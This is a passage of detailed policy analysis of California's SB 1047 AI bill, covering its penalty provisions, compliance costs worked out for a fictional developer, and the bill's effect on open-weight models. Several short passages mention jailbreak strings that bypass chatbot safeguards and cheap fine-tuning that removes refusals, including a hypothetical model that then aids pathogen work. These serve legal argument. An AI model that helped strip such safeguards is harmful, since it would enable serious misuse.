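The main penalty is the first item. The California Legislature allowed it for a violation from 1 January 2026 onwards that did any of the following:

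- caused death or bodily harm to another person
- caused harm to property
- caused the theft or misappropriation of property
- constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety

This list does not include "critical harm," although the drafters used that term throughout the safety duties. It also sets no minimum level of harm, so a broken arm counts as bodily harm and a wrecked delivery van counts as harm to property.

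The Attorney General could have sued over an injury involving a large model only if the developer had broken one of the bill's rules and that violation had caused the injury. A single death caused this way would have been enough.

The last item in the list is ambiguous. "Imminent risk or threat to public safety" could mean that a threat must also be imminent, or that any threat to public safety is enough. On the second reading, the state could have sought penalties well before a danger became imminent. A court would probably have chosen the first reading after considering Calvin's stated purpose of preventing premature enforcement, or similar evidence from the legislature.

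Section 22606 then lists injunctions, declaratory relief (a ruling on what the law requires), monetary damages, punitive damages, legal fees and any other appropriate relief. The condition attached to the main penalty applies to none of these. Its absence matters a good deal for injunctions but makes little practical difference for ordinary damages, because a court cannot compensate a loss that nobody has suffered.

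A developer could also have faced a penalty for silencing or retaliating against a whistleblower, even if no physical harm had occurred. If the violation also broke the Labor Code, the bill applied that code's existing penalty.

### The answer about irreparable injury

In reply, Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, meaning harm that money could not properly repair afterwards. He described the bar as "high but reachable when truly necessary". On this view, the bill did not need to state the condition because judges would apply it anyway.

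This is a good answer to the fear that the state would sue companies over paperwork. A judge asked to order Larkspur to file a form would want to know what harm the missing form was likely to cause. But a condition in the statute would have protected companies more reliably. The legislature had listed injunctions as a remedy for any violation, and a court might therefore have required less proof of harm from the Attorney General than from a private plaintiff.

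The reply also doesn't support Wiener's sentence. An irreparable injury need not be a catastrophe, since a death or a permanent disability would qualify, and a court can act against a *threatened* injury before it happens. If Calvin's account of the law is correct, the state could have gone to court before anyone was harmed.

### Three cases for one model

These conditions mattered more for some violations than for others. The table assumes that the computing power for Larkspur's model cost $200 million at market prices, and that all the events take place after 1 January 2026.

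| Remedy | Missed filing, no danger | Violation that injures one person | Violation that leads to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a first violation | None | Up to $20 million | Up to $20 million |
| Penalty for a later violation | None | Up to $60 million | Up to $60 million |
| Injunction | Listed, but hard to obtain | Likely if the danger continues | Likely if the danger continues |
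| Declaratory relief | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Damages | None, because nobody lost anything | The injured person's losses | Losses from the whole catastrophe |
| Punitive damages | None | Only for malice, oppression or fraud | Only for malice, oppression or fraud |
| Legal fees and costs | Listed | Listed | Listed |

In the first case, Larkspur releases its model on 1 September 2026 and forgets to file the statement of compliance due by 1 October. The model is safe and the company has met every other requirement. The Attorney General could have sued, but could not have recovered the main penalty. A court might have declared the statement overdue and awarded legal fees. In practice, a letter from the Attorney General's office would probably have been enough to get the statement filed. Under the June text, however, a missed filing exposed the company, at least on paper, to a fine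 of tens of millions of dollars.

Some missed filings would have been more dangerous. If someone had stolen the weights of a dangerous model and Larkspur had not reported the theft within 72 hours, the state could have argued that the failure to report was itself an imminent risk to public safety.

In the second case, Larkspur leaves a copy of the model on a poorly protected server, in breach of its duty to secure it. An intruder uses that copy to break into an apartment building's boiler controls, and a resident suffers burns. The burns are nowhere near a critical harm, but if the Attorney General could show that the poor security caused them, Larkspur would have faced a penalty of up to $20 million, damages, and probably an order to fix the server. If another breach injured someone a year later, the maximum penalty would have been $60 million. On Wiener's account of the bill, the state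 could not have sued in either year.

These penalties were maximums, and a judge would have been unlikely to impose $20 million for one burn automatically. The company would also have argued that the intruder, not the server, caused the injury. Still, a company's lawyers would want to know that a small accident could lead to a large penalty.

In the third case, Larkspur releases the model without assessing it or adding the required safeguards, and attackers use it to bring down a regional power grid. Many people die, and the damage comes to $3 billion. The penalty for a first violation is limited to $20 million, the same as for the burned resident, because the limit depended on the cost of training and not on the harm. That is less than 1 percent of the damage. Larkspur could owe much more in damages, for which the bill set no limit.

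Larkspur's total penalty could also have been higher, because the bill left unclear whether a court should count several breaches behind one disaster as one violation or several. If the Attorney General proved three violations, and the second and third counted as "subsequent", the limit would have been $20 million for the first and $60 million for each of the others, or $140 million in total. The bill set no overall limit on a developer's penalties. Penalties would have gone into a state fund for law enforcement, so victims would have had to rely on damages for compensation.

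### Auditors and operators of computing clusters

The bill also allowed penalties against two groups other than developers, up to fixed limits and with no requirement of harm or imminent risk. A company that ran a large computing cluster and failed to check its customers could face a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations.

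Auditors faced the same penalty limits as operators of computing clusters for later violations and for related violations combined. The bill is carelessly worded on first violations, because it applies the $50,000 limit only to the section on computing clusters. The drafters presumably meant it to cover auditors too.

They made a second mistake in the same paragraph. According to Calvin, the amendments were meant to penalise auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations in a report. The bill put that prohibition in paragraph 7 of the audit rules, but the penalty clause referred to paragraph 6, which concerned the developer's duty to publish the report. A dishonest auditor would probably not have escaped the penalty, because the clause also covered any auditor who broke the other audit rules intentionally or with reckless disregard, and a knowing misrepresentation is intentional.

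Somewhat oddly, a developer that hired no auditor could not have been fined unless harm or an imminent risk followed, while an auditor who did the job recklessly could have been fined even if the model was safe. The campaign was open about this in its *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which mentioned fines of $50,000 for auditors and cluster operators and said that the condition of harm or imminent risk applied to "all other violations". It listed injunctions and damages separately. The summary left out the higher limits for repeated violations and wrongly put penalties for retaliation against whistleblowers under the $50,000 rule, but it was right about when the state could act.

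### Later versions of the claim

Brookings repeated a milder form of Wiener's error after the final text was available. It wrote that the Attorney General could now sue companies only "once critical harm is imminent or has already occurred". This allows for action before the harm, but it still treats the condition for the main penalty as a condition for suing at all. It also replaces bodily harm or property damage with critical harm, so under this description the state could not have sued over the burned resident's injuries.

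The sentence is wrong about the bill, but Brookings was not trying to make the bill look lenient. It went on to say that the amendment "significantly decreases the protective power" of SB 1047. A supporter who believed the sentence would have thought the bill was weaker than it was.

The campaign's website was somewhat more accurate. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* described suits against developers who "cause catastrophic harm or threaten public safety" by neglecting the requirements. It included threats, but again suggested that any harm had to be catastrophic. Mowshowitz came closer to the bill's text. He wrote that the Attorney General could fine a developer that broke the rules if harm resulted, and could seek an injunction against one that failed to take reasonable care. He left out fines for imminent risk, but he kept the two remedies separate and did not say that either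 required a catastrophe.

Sympathetic journalists made the same mistake. Kelsey Piper wrote in *Vox* that developers who did not comply would be liable if their system led to a "mass casualty event" or more than $500 million in damage. In an online discussion of the article, one reader who had read the bill objected that liability did not seem to depend on critical harm. The penalty clause mentioned death and bodily harm but set no threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

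Another participant, who had read the bill three or four times, replied that the reader had misunderstood. He thought the state could sue in two situations: when a model had caused a critical harm, and when a developer had broken the rules on transparency and accountability. The reader answered that a company could fail to take reasonable care against critical harm without any such harm occurring. The reader imagined a self-driving car that killed one person after its maker had adopted a much worse safety protocol than its competitors, but was unsure whether the bill would cover such a company or whether a court would accept the argument. The other participant conceded that the text was confusing but still thought the conditions for damages were narrower than the reader suggested.

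The first reader was right about the penalty clause. The reply correctly stressed that the duties of care concerned critical harm, so a developer could not breach them merely by being careless about minor accidents. But the bill did not separately make developers liable for causing a critical harm. If a developer had met every duty and its model had still enabled a catastrophe, the Attorney General would have had no violation to sue over. Wiener's July letter was correct on that point, since it listed a failure by the developer as the first condition of any suit.

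## The claim that compliance would cost next to nothing

Even a company that never harmed anyone would have had to spend time and money on staff, lawyers and an auditor to comply with SB 1047. Several supporters described that expense as small. None said it would be zero, although two writers who defended the bill in spring 2024 came close to saying so.

In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, a May article for the magazine *Asterisk*, Mowshowitz wrote that even leading labs' costs would be "trivial compared to the compute costs of training the model". Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, took up the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. He estimated that training a next-generation model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that safety testing "probably adds less than 1% to the cost".

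On 18 June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and denied that it created "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models". Anthropic was the most careful, writing only of a "feasible compliance burden" in a letter to Newsom on 21 August.

### Which version of the bill they described

Mowshowitz and Alexander wrote before the Assembly amended the bill in June to require an outside audit. The *Asterisk* article came out in May, and Alexander wrote while the Senate was still considering the bill, so before its vote on 21 May. It would be unfair to judge their estimates against the enrolled bill, but anyone who repeated them in August should have checked whether they still held.

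The spring text also exempted models that a developer could show to be safe. Mowshowitz's argument depended heavily on this exemption, because he expected that developers would increasingly qualify for it, which would then make the requirements "trivial".

The exemption was less useful than that suggests. The committee's staff found it confusing that developers had to judge a model before training it, "that is, before it exists". They quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of the bill, which complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer could not judge a model without training it, or train it without judging it. The Chamber overstated the problem, because a developer could still train a model without an exemption by taking on the full duties. But it was right that the exemption was hard to use for a new and more capable model, and the committee removed the exemption.

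The staff wrote "not onerous" in the same analysis that proposed compulsory audits, which makes the phrase harder to excuse by its date. They gave three reasons, none of which concerned the cost of an auditor: the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, its risk assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do, and its shutdown requirement covered only the copies that developers controlled.

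### Cheap in what sense

The claim that compliance would cost next to nothing could mean that it would cost little compared with a training run, that it would cost little in dollars, that it would take little time, or that it would be unlikely to end in court. Another $3 million would matter little to a company that spends $1 billion on computing, but it might bankrupt a ten-person startup.

Complying with a rule can take years even when it costs relatively little money. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites official figures for the environmental impact statements that American federal agencies must write before major projects. A statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million, which is little for a motorway or a dam, but took an average of 1,675 days, or about four and a half years.

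SB 1047 set up no licensing scheme, so companies would not have had to wait for a state agency's approval. However, under the June amendments, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model from 2028. If few firms were accredited by then, developers with finished models might have had to wait for a certificate. The enrolled bill replaced the certificate with a yearly audit that was not required before release.

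| Who | Date (2024) | Outside audit in the text at the time | What they meant by cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | May | Optional | Small beside the computing for a training run |
| Astral Codex Ten | May | Optional | Testing costs small beside training costs |
| Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | 18 June | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Limited to rich developers and mostly familiar work |
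| Anthropic | 21 August | Yearly, from 2028 (from 2026 a day later) | Bearable |

Mowshowitz and Alexander also argued, as a separate point, that the legal risk was small because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and have to prove a deliberate lie. Neither discussed delay, and neither itemised the costs they called small, so readers could not tell how many people or auditors' hours they had in mind.

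### What the state would have paid

The legislature's appropriations committees studied the bill's costs, and BillSponsor lists their analyses, dated 3 May, 16 May and 5 August 2024. These committees examine what a bill would cost the state rather than what it would cost a developer. People who argue about a bill's cost often confuse the two.

Under SB 1047, the state would have paid mainly for a new board, rules for auditors, enforcement by the Attorney General and planning for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. As a rough guide to the scale, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill, lists $2.5 million for CalCompute planning. Developers would not have paid for this. According to the digest of the enrolled bill, in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only if the legislature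 funded them.

The June version of the bill, though, would have passed some of the state's expenses on to developers. The Frontier Model Division, which the August amendments removed, could have charged fees to cover its reasonable running costs, including a fee for each certification. If the division had cost $5 million a year and five companies had split that equally, each would have paid $1 million a year.

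AI regulation can also apply to state agencies. StateScoop's *California's high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* covers a fiscal analysis of AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. The University of California's health system expected to spend over $40 million at the start and $24 million a year afterwards on audits, administration, training and changes to its systems. A hospital network that uses many automated tools differs from a lab with one large model, so these figures can't be used to estimate the cost of SB 1047. They do show that a large organisation can expect a bill requiring audits to cost it tens of millions of dollars.

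### Published estimates for similar duties

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, discusses two official cost estimates for requirements closer to SB 1047's paperwork.

California commissioned the first of these estimates for new rules under its consumer privacy law, which require some businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data. After talking to people in the industry, the state's economists estimated that a company would need 120 hours in its first year. They priced the time at $56.40 an hour, a blend of wages for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. That comes to $6,768 per company in the first year, and 15 to 30 percent of that in each later year. Rinehart objects that many businesses would hire consultants, and at $148 an hour the same work would cost $17,760.

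Cybersecurity audits accounted for about $2.0 billion of the roughly $3.4 billion in first-year statewide costs under the same set of rules, while risk assessments accounted for only $207 million. These totals depend partly on how many businesses each rule covered, so they don't show that one audit costs ten times as much as one assessment. But they suggest that an estimate of SB 1047's costs could be too low if it counted only the filings and left out the audits.

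The other estimate concerned almost the same companies as SB 1047. In 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that developers of very large models report to it every quarter, and estimated that this would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At California's blended wage, that would cost each company less than $19,000 a year.

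Three trade associations told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, suggested that the cost would be between $570,000 and $815,500 a year for each company. She had no obvious expertise in frontier AI, but even her higher figure is 0.8 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. If SB 1047 had required only reports, its supporters would have been right to call the cost trivial.

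Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. For the privacy assessments, Claude and Grok estimated between 400 and 580 hours in the first year, compared with the official 120. ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250 hours for the same assessments, and its estimate of 280 hours for the federal reports was below the official one. These results only partly support Rinehart's conclusion that officials systematically underestimate the hours. Chatbots have no experience of compliance, so their estimates deserve less weight than the trade associations' complaints, even though those were self-interested.

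### A worked estimate

Larkspur, the fictional developer, can help to put a price on the enrolled bill. The estimate below covers its first year and has a low and a high case. In the low case Larkspur already tests its models thoroughly and keeps good records, while in the high case it has to build much of this from scratch. The assumptions are these:

- An extra member of staff costs $432,000 a year. The average wage in the Californian industry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic was $215,968 in 2023, according to Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024). Doubling it allows for benefits, equipment and the higher salaries at leading labs.
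- The auditor works 2,000 hours at $148, or 10,000 hours at $395. Rinehart gives the first rate for cybersecurity consultants and the second for specialist programmers on contract.
- Three or ten people look after the protocol, the statement of compliance, incident reports and staff complaints, and answer the auditor's questions.
- Two people write up tests so that others can repeat them. In the high case, fifteen people run additional tests and Larkspur spends a further $3 million on computing and outside specialists.
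- Secure storage of the protocol, test results and audit reports costs $50,000 or $500,000 a year.
- Lawyers spend 1,000 hours at $100.61, the wage in California's privacy estimate, or 2,000 hours at an outside firm's $1,000.

The hours and headcounts are guesses, and readers who find them unreasonable can substitute their own.

| First-year cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | $0.30 million | $3.95 million |
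| Compliance staff | $1.30 million | $4.32 million |
| Testing beyond current practice | $0.86 million | $9.48 million |
| Record-keeping | $0.05 million | $0.50 million |
| Legal review | $0.10 million | $2.00 million |
| Total | $2.6 million | $20.3 million |
| As a share of a $100 million training run | 2.6% | 20% |
| As a share of a $1 billion training run | 0.26% | 2.0% |

The cost is small in either case for a $1 billion run, though it ranges from noticeable to painful for a company just above the bill's $100 million threshold. The high case is unlikely for such a company, which would probably not hire 25 people to comply with one state's law if it could manage with fewer. But many of the bill's duties were the same for every covered developer, and a smaller one would still have needed a full audit.

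The audit accounts for only 11 percent of the total cost in the low case and 20 percent in the high case. On these assumptions, adding the audit requirement in June did not by itself make compliance expensive. Most of the money goes on people, and how many people a lab needs depends mainly on what it was already doing.

Mowshowitz's claim was about leading labs. Without the audit, the estimated cost of compliance is $2.3 million to $16.3 million. For a lab with a $1 billion run, that is 0.2 to 1.6 percent of the computing cost, which most people would accept as trivial or close to it. His claim was accurate for those companies but less so for others that the spring text might have covered. That text set no minimum cost for a training run, and he himself thought a run at its threshold might cost only tens of millions of dollars. For a $50 million run, even the low estimate is nearly 5 percent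 of the computing cost.

Alexander's 1 percent also looks reasonable for a lab that was already testing. One percent of a $300 million run is $3 million, enough at Larkspur's rate for about seven people, who could do a lot of extra testing. In the high case, the testing would cost about 3 percent of the same run. He noted that Meta was the one big company not yet doing such tests, so he had some idea where his figure might not hold. However, he priced only the testing, although he had just listed protection against hackers and a shutdown capability among the bill's requirements.

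Compliance costs look larger when they are added up over a model's life. Larkspur's $200 million model is in service from 2026 to 2029, and the company would pay for the auditor, compliance staff and record-keeping every year. The four-year total would be about $7.5 million in the low case and $47 million in the high case, or 4 and 23 percent of the training cost. But a developer that trained a new model every year could use the same staff for all of them, which would keep compliance costs close to their first-year share of training spending.

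O'Keefe and Frazier cite research which found that an average American firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on tasks that regulation requires. If Larkspur had 500 employees at $432,000 each, that would come to $2.9 million. In the low case, SB 1047 alone would have cost Larkspur nearly as much as an average firm with the same payroll spends on all regulation. That cost would not be ruinous, but it is more than next to nothing.

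Estimates like this one are often badly wrong. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, examined 200 official estimates of the time and money that paperwork requires. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

### Costs that the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is probably security. The estimate assumes that Larkspur would have bought the required protection against attackers anyway, to keep competitors from stealing its most valuable asset. A lab with weak defences would have had to pay for better ones, possibly much more than for everything in the table combined. Wang and colleagues gave low scores for the security of model weights, so some companies may have needed much stronger defences.

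Strict requirements can also raise the price of ordinary products. O'Keefe and Frazier report that quality-control rules in nuclear power add an estimated 23 percent to the cost of concrete and 41 percent to the cost of steel. AI developers might have faced similar increases if auditors had come to expect special documentation for every server and software library. SB 1047 did not require such documentation, but little in it would have stopped auditors from asking for it.

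Delay could matter more than any of these expenses. Suppose Larkspur expects its new model to bring in $10 million a week, and the pre-release assessment takes four weeks longer than planned. That would postpone $40 million of revenue, about twice the high-case total. Some of the revenue would arrive later, unless customers had signed up with a competitor by then. Only the *extra* weeks count as a cost of the bill, though, since a company might do some testing anyway. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had already tested whether GPT-4 could help with weapons and cyberattacks before releasing it.

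The price of an audit is especially uncertain because the market for AI auditors was young. In July 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), legislators were still considering a bill to enrol AI auditors with the state and set minimum standards for their work. With the first audits under SB 1047 due in 2026, a few qualified firms could have charged almost any price. It is equally possible that, without agreed standards, auditors would have competed to offer the quickest and cheapest check the law allowed, which would have kept costs down but made the audits less useful.

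The industry's behaviour suggests that it did not regard audits as trivial. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that amendments removed the bill's audit requirement to address opponents' concerns. This is only weak evidence about the cost of audits, though, because companies may have objected more to letting outsiders see their internal documents than to the fee.

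Other costs might have fallen. O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about whether to regulate AI, agree that AI systems will increasingly be able to run safety tests, draft reports and correspond with regulators. They suggest that legislators could write laws that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Larkspur could then manage with fewer people than even the low case assumes. It would still need an outside auditor and an executive willing to sign the statement of compliance, and someone would have to check the documents before either could responsibly rely on them.

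### The opponents' figures

Opponents made much larger claims about the bill's economic effects. The most detailed came from a 12 August 2024 study by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which appears on the California Chamber of Commerce's website. The study concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state.

The study does not estimate what compliance would cost any developer. Most of its numbers describe how much California had to lose. The state was home to 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies on a *Forbes* list, and startups in the San Francisco Bay Area had raised $27.4 billion in 2023, more than half the world total. These figures are a good reason to legislate carefully, but they don't show how many companies would leave the state.

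Encina Advisors' study put the income tax from "one AI-related industry" at $1.86 billion a year. That industry is research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, and many of its 111,259 employees had nothing to do with AI. The study also describes a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as an increase of 32 percent, when it is about 132 percent. The error doesn't affect the argument, since only part of that tax came from AI companies.

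Encina Advisors based its case for a mass departure on uncertainty. It argued that startups could not be sure the $100 million threshold excluded them, because nobody knew whether researchers' salaries or data purchases counted towards it. But since 5 June the bill had counted only the market price of the computing power, as the developer reasonably assessed it. Encina Advisors took the question from an Andreessen Horowitz interview of 19 June, two weeks after that wording appeared in the bill.

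The study's next argument was that cheaper computing would gradually bring startups within the bill's computing threshold. The $100 million condition already addressed this for models trained from scratch, but the argument was stronger for fine-tuned models, because the bill did not yet set a minimum cost for them. At 2023 prices of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, enough fine-tuning to make a company a developer under the bill would have cost about $30 million, and prices were falling. Amendments added a minimum cost for fine-tuning a week after the study appeared.

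The bill applied regardless of where a developer had its headquarters, so a company that moved to Texas would have kept all its duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Alexander offered to bet that, if the bill became law, no big AI company would leave California and none would report spending a large share of its budget on compliance. The bill was vetoed, so neither bet could be settled.

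Encina Advisors was more persuasive about the largest developers. Researchers had found in 2023 that strings of apparent gibberish could bypass the safeguards of several leading chatbots. Encina argued that if safeguards are that fragile, a developer might be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk, and the bill would then prohibit it from releasing the model. The developer would lose most of the value of a training run that had cost at least $100 million, a loss far larger than the cost of audits and filings.

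In 2024 a blocked release was still a distant prospect, because even without safeguards a chatbot is only as dangerous as its abilities allow. Mowshowitz thought he could personally give reasonable assurance that no publicly available model had the hazardous capabilities listed in the bill. But the drafters wrote the bill for more capable models, and for those the risk was real. Supporters could reply that a company should bear the loss from a blocked release if its model could help to kill thousands of people and its safeguards did not work. That is a strong defence of the prohibition, but anyone who makes it must accept that compliance would have been very expensive for such a company.

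## The claim that the bill would not hold back open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. Most people in the SB 1047 debate called such models "open source". Meta's Llama models were the best-known American examples, and many startups used them because they could not afford to train their own large models.

Critics had warned that the bill's shutdown and testing duties could amount to a ban on releasing open-weight models. In his 1 July letter, Wiener replied that the bill "does nothing to stifle the power of open source model development". He pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only models within the developer's control. He also cited a planned advisory council on open-source AI and a seat for the open-source community on the board overseeing the bill.

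Wiener made a narrower claim about models that other people modify. Before the June amendments, he told a town hall that a developer would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. In September, MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported a similar assurance that developers were not responsible if someone tweaked an open-source model into what was effectively a different one.

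### What the bill left alone

Critics most often objected to the shutdown duty, but Wiener was largely right that it did not cover copies outside the developer's control. The text of 1 July listed three things a developer had to be able to stop: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz objected that the second item had no condition of control, so the duty would cover published models too. But the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the condition did apply to a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener's reading was therefore the better one, but he overstated the text's clarity when he called it "crystal clear". Brookings also found the wording ambiguous. The August amendments settled the matter by adding the condition to the second item.

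People who downloaded a model and adapted it cheaply had no duties either, because the bill put its safety duties on developers and did not count small fine-tuners as developers. Andreessen Horowitz nonetheless claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Calvin said the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, added in August, further protected open source because no agency could change it. He explained that a person also had to do all of that fine-tuning themselves, so nobody could acquire duties because of work others had done on the model before its release.

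The bill excluded harm from information that was available elsewhere. This also helped publishers of weights, since a developer did not have to worry about a model that repeated a textbook. However, the final text did not count other covered models as alternative sources, so Larkspur, the fictional developer, could not have relied on the exclusion by showing that a rival's published covered model already gave the same instructions.

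Wiener's other two protections, an advisory council and a board seat, would have given open-source developers a voice but would not have excused them from any duty. The August amendments kept the board seat but abolished the Frontier Model Division, which was to appoint the council. Calvin does not list the council among the duties moving to another agency.

No open-weight model of the time would have fallen under the bill, so the dispute was about future models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a journalist's assessment from July 2024, notes that Meta used 3.8×10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, less than half the bill's threshold.

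### Duties that did not stop at the developer's control

The California Legislature used the words "controlled by the developer" in some clauses of the enrolled bill but not others. A court would probably have treated the difference as deliberate.

| Duty in the enrolled bill | Derivatives it covered |
|---|---|
| Protect against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification | Those the developer controlled |
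| Be able to shut down | Those the developer controlled |
| Report safety incidents | Those the developer controlled |
| Test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |
| Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place | All |
| Take reasonable care to make actions traceable | All |
| Take other appropriate measures against unreasonable risk | All |
| Do not release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |

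The tests had to account for later modifications, including "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse", which a malicious user of a published model would try first.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made this change to close a loophole. Under the earlier text, a company could have copied its own model to another machine and called the copy an exempt derivative. The rewritten bill made developers responsible for both models and derivatives. The committee's analysis also said that the open-source community could "rest easy", but this referred only to kill switches in downloaded models. The remark was sound on that point, but a reader who stopped there would have missed the more important change, which was that developers became responsible for derivatives.

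The campaign disclosed part of this in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explained that tests had to account for the possibility of someone making the model more dangerous, and that the safeguards and the ban on release also covered derivatives. The summary did not explain what these rules meant for a company that wanted to publish its model's weights.

### Why publication made the duties heavier

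Suppose Larkspur's new model refuses to help with biological weapons. Larkspur's engineers then fine-tune a copy to stop refusing and find that it gives an amateur real help with a pathogen.

If Larkspur keeps the weights and sells access through its website, the refusals matter a good deal because the company can back them up. It can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts, improve its filters when someone gets around them and, in the worst case, switch the model off. A jury might well accept these measures as reasonable care.

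If Larkspur publishes the weights, it loses all of these tools on the day of release. Anyone can then fine-tune the model at home, and Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The legal question is then how dangerous the model is without its safeguards. The bill applied the same words to both companies, but the publisher would have had to rely on the model lacking the dangerous ability or on finding a safeguard that survived fine-tuning.

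The publisher's risk would also have grown over time. The bill would have required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year, and one that had published its weights and then found a weakness could have fixed its own copy but nobody else's. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* raises the worry that, years later, a jury might condemn precautions that had seemed reasonable at the time of release. Courts are supposed to judge care by what was known at the time, but jurors who have just heard about a disaster may find that difficult.

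Other objections from the industry were weaker. Brooks (2024) wrote *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* as head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image-generating models. He compared the duty to make a model's actions traceable to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. But the bill required only reasonable care, "to the extent reasonably possible", and a publisher could have answered that it had no way of watching private computers. His main objection was to the duty to prevent misuse and modification, but that was one of the duties that covered only derivatives the developer controlled.

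### Models that other people modify

Wiener's remarks on modified models were true once fine-tuning passed the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost. Whoever did the fine-tuning then became the developer of a new covered model. The spring version of the bill had no threshold for fine-tuning, and Wiener kept his promise to add one.

But the modifications that most worried safety researchers are far smaller. Someone who spends $2.50 on removing safeguards is about four million times below the dollar threshold. That copy would normally have remained a derivative, and the duties in the lower half of the table would still have applied to the original developer. (The definition's odd drafting might have let a lawyer argue that cheap fine-tuning fell outside it. The argument would not have helped much, because the unmodified copy was a derivative too, and the question would have been whether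 publishing it materially enabled the harm.)

The committee staff doubted in June whether developers could carry this responsibility. The threshold was nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model from scratch, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear" that developers could guarantee a model's safety up to that threshold. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples. The staff put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data.

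Their remedy was to let a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027. The August amendments partly undid this by setting a permanent minimum of $10 million. The minimum protected small fine-tuners, but it also prevented any agency from transferring the bill's duties to someone who had made a cheap modification. That person would still have been subject to criminal law and ordinary lawsuits.

The developer was not responsible for everything a modified copy did. Calvin explained that if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer had not "materially enabled" the harm. This limits the developer's responsibility in principle, but few criminals can build a model that costs more than $100 million to train.

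Wiener's September remark was accurate but omitted that the tweaking had to cost more than $10 million. A listener would not have guessed this from the word "tweaks", and might have taken "effectively" a different model to mean one that behaves differently.

Some of his allies openly defended the wider responsibility. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz strongly disagreed that a developer's responsibility should end as soon as anyone fine-tunes its model. He thought ending it there was close to having no rules on open models, since a developer could add precautions that were trivial to undo.

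### The concession from Brookings

The Brookings commentary, which defended the bill against most of its critics, acknowledged that SB 1047 made open release harder to the extent that a jury would find it careless to publish a dangerous model without restriction. It added that this mattered only if existing tort law did not already require similar care.

That reply is partly right, since a reckless publisher might have lost a negligence case even without the bill. But no court had decided such a case, and the bill's "materially enabled" wording might have made it easier for the state to win one when a criminal had caused the harm.

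The bigger difference is that negligence law normally gives nobody a claim until someone is hurt, whereas the bill would have prohibited the release itself and let the Attorney General ask a court to stop it. This matters less for a model on a company's own servers, because a judge can order it offline after the first injury. Such an order achieves very little once the weights are public. SB 1047 would therefore have added most to tort law for open-weight models, where Brookings suggested it might add nothing.

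Even a bill that merely restated existing law could have affected open release. If SB 1047 had made developers aware of a duty they had overlooked, some would presumably have withheld models they would otherwise have published.

Wiener's July sentence was wrong, because "nothing" excludes these effects. The version of the bill in print that day was also stricter than the one Brookings described. It required reasonable assurance that derivatives posed no unreasonable risk, and it banned release if a derivative "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The enrolled bill uses "will" and "materially enable" instead. Wiener could have defended the narrower claim that the bill left open models alone unless they were dangerous. Mowshowitz took roughly that position when he told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

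### Whether open release would have ended

Opponents went much further. In a letter asking Newsom for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that the bill imposed liability "foreclosing" the open release of large models. It claimed that developers would be liable for any harm from a model built on theirs, whatever third parties had done. Brooks predicted that few if any developers would still publish models and that open innovation would come to "a grinding halt", though he conceded that the bill did not expressly prohibit open technology.

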